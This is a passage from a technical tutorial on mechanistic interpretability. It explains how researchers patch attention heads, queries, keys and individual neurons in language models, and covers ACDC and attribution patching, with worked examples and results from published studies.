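| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Last token to second "John" | To the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Second "John" to first "John" | Mostly to the S-inhibition heads' values |
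| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" to the token after the first | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Token after first "John" to first "John" | To the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Varies | To the logits, after removing the name movers |

Patching a head's query, key and value inputs separately can reveal effects that an output patch would combine. For example, two duplicate token heads affect the S-inhibition heads through both values and keys, apparently in opposite directions, so patching either duplicate token head's output would show only the net effect.

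When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over. Someone who ran only that experiment might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

The 26 heads together retained 87% of the full model's logit difference, but the list is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the same subsets of heads from the circuit and from the full model, using a greedy search to find the subsets that made the results differ most. The largest gap they found was 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference.

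### Queries and keys in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether such methods work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, particularly how it gets from the text of the right answer to its letter. Forty-five components, 32 of them heads, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the right letter. One group of these heads, which they call correct letter heads, attends from the last token to the letter of the right answer.

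Head 18 in layer 24 had a large total effect on the logits but little direct effect, so a search limited to direct effects would have missed it. The head attends to the text of the right answer, and path patching showed that its output enters the queries of the correct letter heads, much as the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers.

The researchers then tested how much of the correct letter heads' queries and keys matters. From 1,024 prompts, they collected the queries at the last token and the keys at the four letters. They subtracted the averages and kept the three directions with the most variance, which accounted for about 65 to 80% of the total. They computed attention patterns from the source prompt's queries and keys, reduced to these three directions, and patched the patterns in at the last token. The effect on the loss was the same as with the full vectors.

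Three dimensions are always enough to separate four letters, because four points that average to zero span at most three dimensions. The more informative result is that the rest of the variation in the queries and keys could be dropped without harm.

The reduced vectors might represent "second item in a list" or "B". When random capitals replaced A to D, patching the reduced patterns recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so both descriptions seem partly right. With the digits 1 to 4, the heads didn't seem to contribute at all, but this result is hard to interpret because the model did poorly on that version.

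### Patching queries and keys directly

More recent studies have patched queries to move a question from one prompt to another. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B lists of items with questions about them. The source prompt might ask for the fruit in one list, and the base prompt for the vehicle in another. Copying the queries of selected heads from the end of the source prompt to the end of the base prompt made these heads attend to the fruit in the base list. In 86.3% of cases, the model then ranked that fruit above the other items. Patching the heads' outputs would instead have carried over information about the fruit in the source list.

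To test the keys, they also swapped the fruit's keys with those of an unrelated item in the base list. The heads then attended to the unrelated item, and the model chose it in 78.3% of cases. So the queries carry the criterion, and the keys carry the properties it applies to.

Patching one head often had too little effect, because other heads counteracted the change. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained an on/off mask over all heads, which selected 79 for this task, fewer than 2% of the total. Accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5% when these heads could attend only to the start-of-text token, but was 99.6% when random heads were restricted in the same way. Small groups of heads also share effects in models that mix attention with other kinds of layer. *The Key Handoff* (2026) found that eight attention heads transmit most of the effect of a lookup in one such model, Nemotron-H.

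The query patch almost always failed when the question came before the list. Further patching suggested that, in this order, the model marks each item as a match or not while reading it, so the final query doesn't have to carry the criterion. A query patch can therefore fail on one prompt format and succeed on another for the same task.

Gandikota and colleagues separated the effects of queries and keys in the panel task by choosing pairs of runs in which each possible effect would produce a different letter. They patched heads at the word naming the shape, where the model determines which panel to read.

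| Patch at the shape word | Answer the model gave | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | Base image's letter in the shape the source question named | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | Base image's letter where the source image had the requested shape | 83.1% |
| Both queries and keys | Base image's letter at the source run's chosen panel | 95.0% |
| Image values read by 16 heads | Unchanged | 95.4% |

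The value patch had no effect because these heads pass on the location of a panel, which was the same in both images. Other heads read the letter later. With the query patch, the model answered from the source run's panel in 8.1% of cases, which suggests that some of the queries already contained a location worked out by earlier heads. When the researchers ranked the heads to avoid mixing the question with the location, the patch transferred only the question, but it required 128 heads.

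### When the query and the key have to match

Changing only one side of a query–key match can have no effect even if both sides matter. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a likely example in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model short stories, such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and asked what one of the characters believes a container holds.

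They propose that the model labels each drink as first or second and later carries the label it needs to the final token. There the label forms part of a query, which attention matches with a key containing the copy of the label stored at the drink. To test this, they took the final token's residual stream from a source story, which had different drinks and the characters in the opposite order, and patched it into the base story. Patching at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer with the other drink in the base story, apparently because the patch moved the label. Patching after layer 56 made it answer with the source story's drink, apparently because the patch moved the drink itself.

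Another experiment changed whether one character could see what the other did. Patching only the sentence that stated whether the character could see worked at layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In the layers between, the patch worked only when it included both sets of tokens. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the two sets have to match at this stage, so patching only one breaks the match.

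This evidence is indirect because the experiments patched the residual stream that feeds the queries and keys, not the queries and keys of particular heads. It is still a good reason to try patching queries and keys together before treating null results from patching each alone as proof that a match between them plays no role.

### Forcing where a head attends

An experimenter can also set an attention pattern by hand. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) does this with four heads in GPT-2 Small (2.9, 3.6, 4.3 and 6.0) that earlier work identified because they attend from verbs to their subjects. In "The flower by the bed is", the next word could be "blooming", which fits the flower, or "made", which fits the bed. If the model uses these heads to identify the subject, forcing them to attend only to "bed" should make "made" the more likely continuation.

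They measured the model's preference on a scale where 1 matches a sentence with only the true subject and 0 matches one with only the other noun. Forcing the four heads to attend from the verb to the other noun lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72. The model still favoured the true subject, and the average fell below 0.5 in only 4.7% of resampled sets of sentences.

Four random heads served as a control. On the chosen word pairs, they had a larger effect than the syntax heads in 12.3% of resamples, so the difference wasn't significant at the usual 5% level. This fell to 3.5% when the effect was measured on the whole next-word distribution. The evidence that the syntax heads have a special influence is therefore mixed, and their influence on the choice between the two words was modest.

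Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also reach the prediction by other routes. A different set of heads could still carry most of this information, because the four were chosen for where they attend, not for their effect on the output. How heads are chosen can matter a great deal. In the panel task, Gandikota and colleagues compared their 32 heads, chosen by effect, with 100 heads that an earlier study had chosen by attention. The larger set did worse in both the query patch (64.2% against 74.0%) and the value patch (50.0% against 93.7%).

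A less disruptive test prevents a head from attending to particular tokens and lets the softmax redistribute the weight. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) used this on Qwen3-14B and found that one head's effect depended on what it read from an earlier mention of an item. The paper notes that this doesn't show which property of that mention mattered. Holding an attention pattern at its base values while patching elsewhere can also help diagnose what a learned subspace patch is doing.

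### Shared keys, saturated attention and heads with several jobs

In GPT-2, every head has its own keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values, so patching a stored key affects every head in the group. In Qwen3-VL-8B, four heads share each set, so Gandikota and colleagues changed the key that one head uses and kept the original key for the other three.

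*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids patching shared keys and values by patching each head's weighted sum of values, just before the output matrix. This isolates the head but doesn't separate where it attends from what it copies. TransformerLens instead gives each head its own copy of the shared key and value matrices, so each head's keys and values can be patched separately. Patching one copy creates a somewhat artificial state, because in the original model a changed key would affect every head in the group.

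Rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys according to their position, so a query saved after the rotation still encodes its old position. Sen Sharma and colleagues saved queries before the rotation so that the model could apply the new position.

A large change in attention scores can have little effect on the weights after the softmax. Suppose a head scores one token 10 points above the only alternative, giving it a weight of 0.99995. A patch that cuts the gap to 5 points lowers the weight only to 0.993, so the output hardly changes. If the gap had started at 1 point, the same 5-point drop would have lowered the weight from 0.73 to 0.02. If two earlier heads each supply 5 points of a 10-point gap, patching either one alone has little effect, but patching both lowers the weight to 0.5. It helps to record the scores as well as the weights. Gradient-based estimates of patching effects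 have the same problem when attention is saturated.

Finally, one head may have several functions. In the panel task, the 16 heads that first match the question to a panel also help the model keep track of its place when it lists several answers. Gandikota and colleagues replaced these heads' keys with those from an image in which the last written letter had moved one panel to the right. The model then continued from the letter's new panel in 84.2% of cases. Patching these heads only at the question token or only at an answer token would therefore reveal only one of their functions.

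Induction heads usually help continue a repeated sequence, but in the IOI circuit their output gives later heads information about where the repeated name first appeared. A head's usual name is therefore weak evidence about its role in a new task, and patching the head at every position at once can combine the effects of several roles into a single number.

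## Patching single neurons and sets of neurons

An experimenter can also patch the entries of a vector one at a time. Many papers call any such entry a neuron, including entries of the residual stream and of attention-head outputs. In the strict sense, neurons are only the hidden activations of an MLP, and results for the other entries may not carry over to them.

### Causal mediation analysis

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was the first work of this kind on language models. It adapted causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, to study gender bias. The method separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator. In a language model, the cause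 is a change to the prompt, and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

For the prompt "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In their example, the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed them to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.

Let y(a, b) be the ratio when the model reads prompt a but the mediator has the value it takes on prompt b. With "nurse" as the base and "man" as the source, the three effects are:

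total effect = y(source, source) / y(base, base) − 1

natural direct effect = y(source, base) / y(base, base) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(base, source) / y(base, base) − 1

Vig and colleagues averaged each effect over all prompts. They measured the natural indirect effect with an ordinary patch, which copies the neuron's value from the "man" run into the "nurse" run. They measured the natural direct effect with the reverse patch, which runs the model on "man" but holds the neuron at its "nurse" value. If the indirect effect is large, changing the neuron is enough to change the output. If the direct effect is well below the total effect, the change in output depends on the neuron.

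The first two ratios in the table below are from the paper. The other two are invented, on the assumption that the neuron's "man" value multiplies the ratio by 1.5 under either prompt.

| Prompt | Neuron's value from | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.14 | none |
| man | man | 13.1 | total: 92.6 |
| man | nurse | 8.73 | direct: 61.4 |
| nurse | man | 0.21 | indirect: 0.5 |

The direct and indirect effects sum to 61.9, well short of the total effect of 92.6. The sum would equal the total effect only if the neuron changed the ratio by the same amount under both prompts, but here it changes the ratio by the same factor.

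### What the early studies found

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. Their "neurons" were entries of each layer's output vector at the profession word, so they were residual-stream coordinates. For attention heads, they changed "she" to "he" in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and patched the attention weights from the pronoun.

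In GPT-2 Small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all neurons, and 57% of that group were in the word embeddings or the first layer. The remaining heads and neurons may still matter. Many of them lowered the effect, so a set containing only units that raise it can match the total without including the rest.

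In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues applied the same formulas to subject-verb agreement. They switched the subject between singular and plural and measured the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, patched one neuron at a time, and averaged the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer.

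In GPT-2, the effects grew steadily towards the last layers when the verb directly followed the subject. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to zero. Finlayson and colleagues took these two patterns as evidence of two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement.

Token position could produce much the same pattern. If the patch is at the word that changes, as in Vig and colleagues' design, its effect in late layers depends on where that word is in the prompt. A subject at the end of the prompt feeds the logits directly, so late-layer patches keep their effect. When other words follow the subject, late-layer patches there lose their effect, as in a residual-stream sweep.

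Finlayson and colleagues also found that larger models had lower peak effects, spread over more layers, and that similar sentence structures shared more of their top neurons. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They established the formulas and the practice of measuring neurons by their effects, but they used small models, and little in the architecture distinguishes the coordinates they measured from other directions.

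### Why single effects do not add up

GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and later layers mostly respond to the combined output of many of them, so patching one neuron rarely changes the model's output much. Adding up the effects of single patches also doesn't give the effect of patching the same neurons together. Vig and colleagues compared this sum with the joint effect for their residual-stream neurons. Patching all of those neurons at once must give the total effect, because the patch replaces everything at the one word that differs between the prompts.

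| GPT-2 version | Sum of single-neuron effects | All neurons patched together |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 |

Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons strengthen each other's effects, but much of the gap could come from measuring effects as ratios. Suppose 100 neurons each multiply the ratio by the same factor, don't otherwise interact, and together multiply it by 113. Their joint effect is 112. Each neuron alone multiplies the ratio by 1.048, for an effect of 0.048, so the single effects sum to only 4.8, close to the 4.0 in the table.

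The same arithmetic may explain why the effects of heads did nearly add up, with gaps of 0.7% to 11.3%. The total effect in that experiment was only 0.25 for GPT-2 Small, and for an effect this small the calculation gives a sum of 0.22. Logit differences don't have this problem, because multiplying the ratio by a fixed factor always adds the same amount to its logarithm.

Even when measured in logits, the effects of patching neurons one at a time can fail to add up to the effect of patching them together. If neuron A affects the output only through a later neuron B, patching either one might move the logit difference by 1, and patching both also moves it by 1, so adding the single effects counts one signal twice. This is especially likely for residual-stream entries, which carry over from layer to layer. In Vig and colleagues' maps, for example, an entry often had similar effects in consecutive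 layers.

Multiplication inside the model has the opposite effect. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model that sends one number down two branches and multiplies the results. If the number is 3, the output is 9. Adding 1 to the number before the split gives 4 × 4 = 16, a gain of 7. Adding 2 on one branch only gives 5 × 3 = 15, a gain of 6. Doing both gives 6 × 4 = 24, a gain of 15, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate gains. Transformers contain many such products, for example where attention weights multiply values.

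### Ranking, greedy addition and learned masks

The effect of patching a set of neurons isn't the sum of the effects of patching each one alone, so the method for choosing the set matters. The simplest method ranks neurons by their individual effects and takes the top k. Greedy addition starts with the best neuron, then repeatedly adds whichever neuron most improves the set so far. A learned mask gives every neuron a switch or a strength, and an optimiser adjusts them all together, with a limit or a penalty on how many neurons the mask uses.

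Suppose neurons A and B carry the same signal, so that patching either or both moves the output by 5. Neuron C moves it by a further 3. Neurons D and E do nothing alone but move it by 10 together. If we can choose only two neurons, ranking them by individual effect picks A and B, for an effect of 5. Greedy addition picks A or B first and then C, for an effect of 8. Neither method finds D and E. A learned mask can find them if it starts with both partly switched on, because patching either one more strongly then increases the effect.

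Greedy addition is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible effect only if extra neurons never reduce the effect and each adds less as the set grows. Patching breaks both conditions, as D and E show for the second. Greedy addition also takes far more compute, with about 3.7 million patched runs per prompt to choose 100 of GPT-2 Small's MLP neurons, compared with 36,864 to rank them all. Vig and colleagues used both methods for heads, but had only enough compute to rank neurons, which they added in blocks of 96. Later studies often replace the patched runs with gradient-based estimates.

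A learned mask is more flexible and therefore easier to overfit. The optimiser can select any set of neurons that produces the target output, even if the model doesn't rely on them for ordinary prompts. Testing on new prompts can detect overfitting to the examples, but it can't show that the model normally uses the set. To check that, the experimenter also has to remove the neurons and see whether the behaviour suffers, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did for the 79 heads their mask selected.

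### Agreement and state capitals in Llama

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also studied subject-verb agreement, using Llama 3.1 8B and neurons in the strict sense. They used four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" (are/is) to "The athlete that the managers like" (does/do). For each kind, they used 300 pairs of prompts to choose neurons and 40 for testing. They ranked the neurons by estimated effect on the logit difference and took the top k, counting a neuron separately at each token position.

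To test a set, they replaced all the other MLP neurons' activations with averages over a dataset, and left attention running. Let m be the resulting logit difference. The two scores are:

faithfulness = (m with only the set intact − m with no neurons intact) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons intact)

completeness = (m with only the set averaged out − m with no neurons intact) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons intact)

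A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1, because it is enough to produce the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains without it.

About 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons (0.04%) together came close to both scores, averaged over the four tasks. This result covers only the MLPs' contribution, because attention could still move information about the subject freely.

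Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many entries of the MLP's output as hidden activations to get similar scores. The output is a linear mixture of the hidden activations, so the gap comes from the choice of coordinates. This is the best evidence so far that the nonlinearity makes individual neurons useful units. It also suggests earlier studies that found neurons to be a poor basis often examined the wrong activations.

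Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned directions. When they estimated effects with integrated gradients, the usual method, they still needed somewhat fewer features than neurons. With RelP, a newer method that takes one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients, the neuron sets were about as small as the feature sets. Neurons also worked well in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in Llama when the researchers chose the neurons without paired prompts.

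In a second experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For Dallas, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked 23 of these that had clear automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

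A single neuron can have a strong effect by itself. One neuron in layer 23 responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling its activation between 0 and 2 times the normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. But this neuron ranked highest in its group, and the researchers had picked the 23 neurons by hand because their descriptions made sense. The other 234 are a better guide to typical neurons in such a circuit.

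### Learning which entries to shift

Given "Q: Ecuador A:", a model answers "Quito" if its prompt also includes ten country-capital pairs, but it usually fails without them. Ernst and colleagues' method, distributed sparse interventions, shifts a small number of activations so that the model answers correctly without examples or a description of the task.

They use "neurons" to mean the entries of the attention heads' outputs at the last token, before the output matrix is applied. Their three models each have between 69,632 and 147,456 of these.

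1. For each entry, compute the average difference between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none.
2. Estimate how much adding this difference would raise the right answer's logit, and start with the n highest-ranked entries.
3. Let an optimiser change both the entries and the strength of each shift to make the right answer more probable, using at most n entries.
4. Repeat from ten starting points, with up to 50 steps each.

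The third step is similar to a learned mask, but it gives each entry a strength instead of turning it on or off. The intervention also adds a fixed shift to the value, whereas a patch replaces the value.

Six of the 12 tasks tested were abstractive, such as translating into French, and the other six were extractive, such as picking the fruit from a list. The table shows average accuracy on new prompts, judged by only the first token of the answer.

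| Tasks | Model | No intervention | Top 64 by ranking | 64 learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive | Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 66% | 89% |
| Abstractive | Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 53% | 87% |
| Abstractive | Gemma 3 4B | 1% | 72% | 86% |
| Extractive | Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 73% | 98% |
| Extractive | Qwen 3 8B | 3% | 65% | 98% |
| Extractive | Gemma 3 4B | 12% | 74% | 96% |

For many tasks, 4 to 32 entries were enough. Adding one vector to the whole residual stream, a common alternative, did worse, averaging 33% to 63% in Llama and Qwen even at the best layer for each task. Spreading the entries across layers helped considerably when there were fewer than 64, but with 64 or more, a single layer could do as well.

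Some of the improvement over ranking may come from better strengths, because the ranked entries all shared one strength while the learned entries each had their own. But the two methods also chose substantially different entries, and ranking made clear mistakes. In a translation task, some of the 16 top-ranked entries lowered the right answer's logit when shifted alone.

These results are better evidence about how to control the model than about how it works. An optimiser that can choose the size of each shift can find an effective push even if the model normally recognises the task in some other way. Accuracy also hides partial transfer, because an answer counts as correct as long as the right token ranks first. In a further test on Gemma 2 9B, Ernst and colleagues learned a separate set of 256 entries for each of 150 concepts, to make the model write about that concept. Eighty-one entries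 appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so they are unlikely to represent any one concept and probably affect text generation in some general way.

### Removing neurons and comparing with random ones

Other researchers choose neurons by what they respond to, without first measuring the neurons' effects. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for residual-stream entries that were larger for grammatical than for ungrammatical sentences. They did this for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, then set the top 1% of entries to zero.

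This lowered accuracy on held-out sentences by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random entries. The drop ranged from 20.91 points in a Gemma model to 0.76 in a DeepSeek model. The choice of entries was quite stable, since the sets chosen from two halves of the data for the same phenomenon overlapped by 63% to 95%. But phenomena with more stable sets didn't show larger drops, so an entry can respond reliably to grammar without the model depending on it.

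In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure on the attention and MLP parts of each layer. They trained small 12-layer models on English and one of 15 other languages, then selected the 5% of units in each part that responded most to grammatical English. Setting the selected units in both parts to zero lowered accuracy by about 3 points, compared with less than 1 point for random units. The attention units mattered slightly more than the MLP neurons, though there were fewer of them.

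They also removed entries from the residual stream, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues had done, but removing the selected entries did no more damage than removing random ones. Without the random control, the drop would have looked like evidence that the selected entries handle grammar. The result is consistent with residual-stream entries generally being poor units to intervene on, though it doesn't explain the large drops in the Gemma model.

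When a translation into the other language came before the English sentence, however, removing the selected residual-stream entries lowered performance by nearly 5 points, more than removing the attention and MLP units. Issam and colleagues suggest that later layers normally compensate for the removal, but that the translation shifts the relevant units into the last layers, which have no layers after them to compensate. The attention units also became more important, while the importance of the MLP neurons hardly changed. This makes sense if attention brings in information from the translation.

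Setting a neuron to zero is a less specific test than patching it. Zero may be an unusual value for that neuron, and zeroing deletes all the information it carries, including what two matched prompts would share. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their test with average values instead of zeros and again found larger drops than for random entries. A stricter control would use random neurons from the same layers with similar typical activations, since removing a very active neuron is likely to do more damage whatever its role.

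### The case for neurons and the case against

Neurons are part of the model, so an experimenter doesn't have to train anything to find them, and two groups that patch neuron 8079 in layer 23 of the same model are patching the same thing. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activation, so part of the model's computation ends up in an error term, and a second autoencoder trained on the same layer may give different features. An optimiser also has less freedom with neurons than with arbitrary directions, because it can only select from a fixed set.

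The agreement results show that these advantages don't always require much larger circuits. But grammatical number is an easy case because it has only two values and affects a large share of English sentences, so a model is likely to represent it strongly. Rarer or vaguer concepts may be spread over far more neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their work, noting that directions that don't line up with single entries might reveal structure they missed.

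Even a small set of neurons can be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Many of these neurons are probably also polysemantic, so a patch that seems to copy only the intended information on closely matched prompts may copy much else on varied text.

Patching 200 neurons replaces 200 dimensions of the model's state. The model might represent a subject's grammatical number in only one dimension, a weighted sum of the 200 activations, just as the output in the two-entry example depended only on the sum of the entries. Patching all 200 neurons works equally well whether they carry one shared quantity or 200 separate ones, so the experimenter has to patch directions that combine neurons to tell these cases apart.

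## Searching from coarse units to fine ones, and what it costs

Before patching directions, an experimenter needs to know where in the model to look. Patching every unit separately is the most thorough approach, but the number of runs grows quickly as the units get smaller.

### Counting the runs

Each patch takes one model run per pair of prompts. Nanda uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which has 15 tokens in GPT-2 Small, including a start-of-text token. At each token, the model has 12 residual-stream states (one per layer), 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons.

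The table compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024 that has 126 layers, each with 128 heads and 53,248 neurons. Many newer large models split each MLP into "experts", only some of which process a given token, so their neurons are harder to count.

| Unit patched at each of 15 tokens | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream state | 180 | 1,890 |
| Attention head | 2,160 | 241,920 |
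| MLP neuron | 552,960 | 100,638,720 |

Averaging over 100 prompt pairs multiplies these counts by 100. Each run of the larger model also takes about 3,000 times as much computation, because the computation needed for a short run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

Two shortcuts reduce computation without losing information. The first is to skip patches that can't have any effect. Nanda's other prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so the prompts are identical for the first ten tokens, and skipping patches there removes two thirds of the runs. The second is to start each patched run at the patched layer, using saved base activations for the earlier layers, which roughly halves the average computation per run.

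### A staged search

Looking only inside the units that matter saves more compute. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, such as residual-stream states, then moving to finer ones. For the IOI pair, a staged search could go as follows.

1. Patch the residual stream at every layer and token (180 runs). The effect moves from the second mention of a name to the last token around layers 7 and 8.
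2. Patch the 12 heads in each of layers 7, 8 and 9 at those two tokens (12 × 3 × 2 = 72 runs).
3. Patch every neuron of one promising MLP at one token (3,072 runs).

The total is 3,324 runs, about 166 times fewer than patching every neuron at every token. In Llama 3.1 405B, the same plan takes 1,890 + 768 + 53,248 = 55,906 runs, about 1,800 times fewer. On a 1,000-token prompt, the first stage alone would take 126,000 runs, so it would make sense to start by patching whole blocks of tokens.

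### When a coarse patch hides an important unit

A staged search never looks inside a unit that seems unimportant at the coarse stage. This is risky because a coarse patch measures only the net effect of everything in the unit.

Suppose an experimenter chooses layers by patching each layer's whole attention output at the last token, and drops any layer that changes the logit difference by less than 0.3. In one layer, patching head A alone raises the logit difference by 1.5, patching head B alone lowers it by 1.4, and patching any of the other ten heads has no effect. If these effects are additive, patching the whole layer raises the logit difference by only 0.1, so the experimenter drops the layer and misses two important heads. This mistake could happen with GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, because layer 10 contains both a name mover head (10.0) and a negative name mover head (10.7).

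One safeguard is to split a unit into random halves and patch each half before dropping the unit from the search. Heads A and B land in different halves 55% of the time (6/11), and their effects of 1.5 and −1.4 then become visible. Three random splits separate the heads at least once 91% of the time and take six runs, compared with 12 to patch every head. For an MLP with 3,072 neurons, three splits still take six runs, compared with 3,072 to patch every neuron, and separate any given pair 87% of the time.

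Backup components cause a milder version of the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of the effect of a disrupted one. A head that contributes 1 point to the logit difference might then seem to contribute only 0.3, so the threshold for dropping a unit should be low.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

A list of important heads doesn't show which heads use other heads' outputs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for these connections. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that could read its output.

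1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold.
2. Take the node nearest the output and consider its incoming edges one at a time.
3. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, leaving all other edges as they are.
4. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's. The usual measure is KL divergence, which compares the two distributions over the next token.
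5. If the increase is below the threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
6. Repeat for the next node, working back to the input.

Because removed edges stay removed, ACDC can detect redundancy that a sweep would miss. If edges A and B carry the same signal, a sweep that corrupts one edge at a time scores both at zero. When ACDC removes A, B becomes essential, so ACDC keeps it. But which edge survives depends only on the order of testing, so an edge missing from the final circuit may still be one the model uses.

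KL divergence also helps with components that push the output away from the right answer. Removing such a component looks like an improvement when measured by logit difference, but KL divergence penalizes any change in the output. The drawback, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, is that this includes changes unrelated to the task.

Conmy and colleagues' search method, ACDC, recovered most of the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. On the task of completing a span of years, it kept 68 edges in GPT-2 Small, all of which were in the earlier circuit. But the search takes a lot of compute, because GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges when each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately, and testing each edge takes a run of the model. The runs also have to happen largely in sequence, since each result determines the graph for the next test.

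### Attribution patching: estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching replaces the patched runs with an estimate. Let m be the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of one activation h while the input stays the same. The effect of a patch is the first expression below, and the second is its first-order approximation:

m(h_source) − m(h_base) ≈ g · (h_source − h_base)

Here g is the gradient of the metric m at h_base, the rate at which m changes with each entry of h. The method has four steps.

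1. Run the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the base prompt and save its activations.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric on the base prompt. This is the procedure that computes gradients in training, and it gives g for every activation in the model.
4. For each unit, multiply the difference between the two runs by the gradient, entry by entry, and add up the results.

The estimate for a subspace patch uses P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base) as the difference. The estimate for an edge multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, so the same three passes give scores for edges too.

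A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes. Nanda compares this with the 120,000 forward passes needed to patch every head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a speedup of about 30,000 times. For all the neurons of GPT-2 Small on the 15-token prompt, the speedup would be about 138,000 times.

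The estimate is exact when the metric depends linearly on the patched activation. In the earlier example of a head that reads two tokens, patching both values changed the head's contribution from 3.64 to 2.48, and the gradient gives exactly this change because the attention weights stay fixed. Patching the query lowered the contribution by 2.28, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 1.26 because the softmax is nonlinear.

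### Why large patches break the estimate

The approximation works best when the patch changes the model's state only slightly. One reason is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Suppose the state has two entries, the model rescales it to length 1, and the metric is the second rescaled entry minus the first. At the base state (10, 0), the metric is −1 and its gradient is (0, 0.1). The gradient is zero for the first entry because stretching the vector along its own direction has no effect after rescaling.

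| Source state | True effect of the patch | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 0.104 | 0.1 |
| (0, 10) | 2 | 1 |
| (−10, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The first patch is like replacing one head's output, a small part of the residual stream. The other two replace most of the state, and the last estimate misses the effect entirely.

Nanda found the same pattern on IOI in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for most layers' attention and MLP outputs, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and there is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly between the embeddings of two different words. The residual stream estimates were poor even near the last layer, where Nanda had expected an almost perfect match. Holding LayerNorm's rescaling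 factor constant may improve the estimates, if the model doesn't use LayerNorm for some computation.

Attribution patching also varies one activation at a time. If two signals have an effect only in combination, both estimates can be zero. Nanda therefore recommends the method for generating hypotheses, and suggests checking the highest-scoring units with real patches. This check catches false positives with a few extra runs, but it misses false negatives because it skips low-scoring units.

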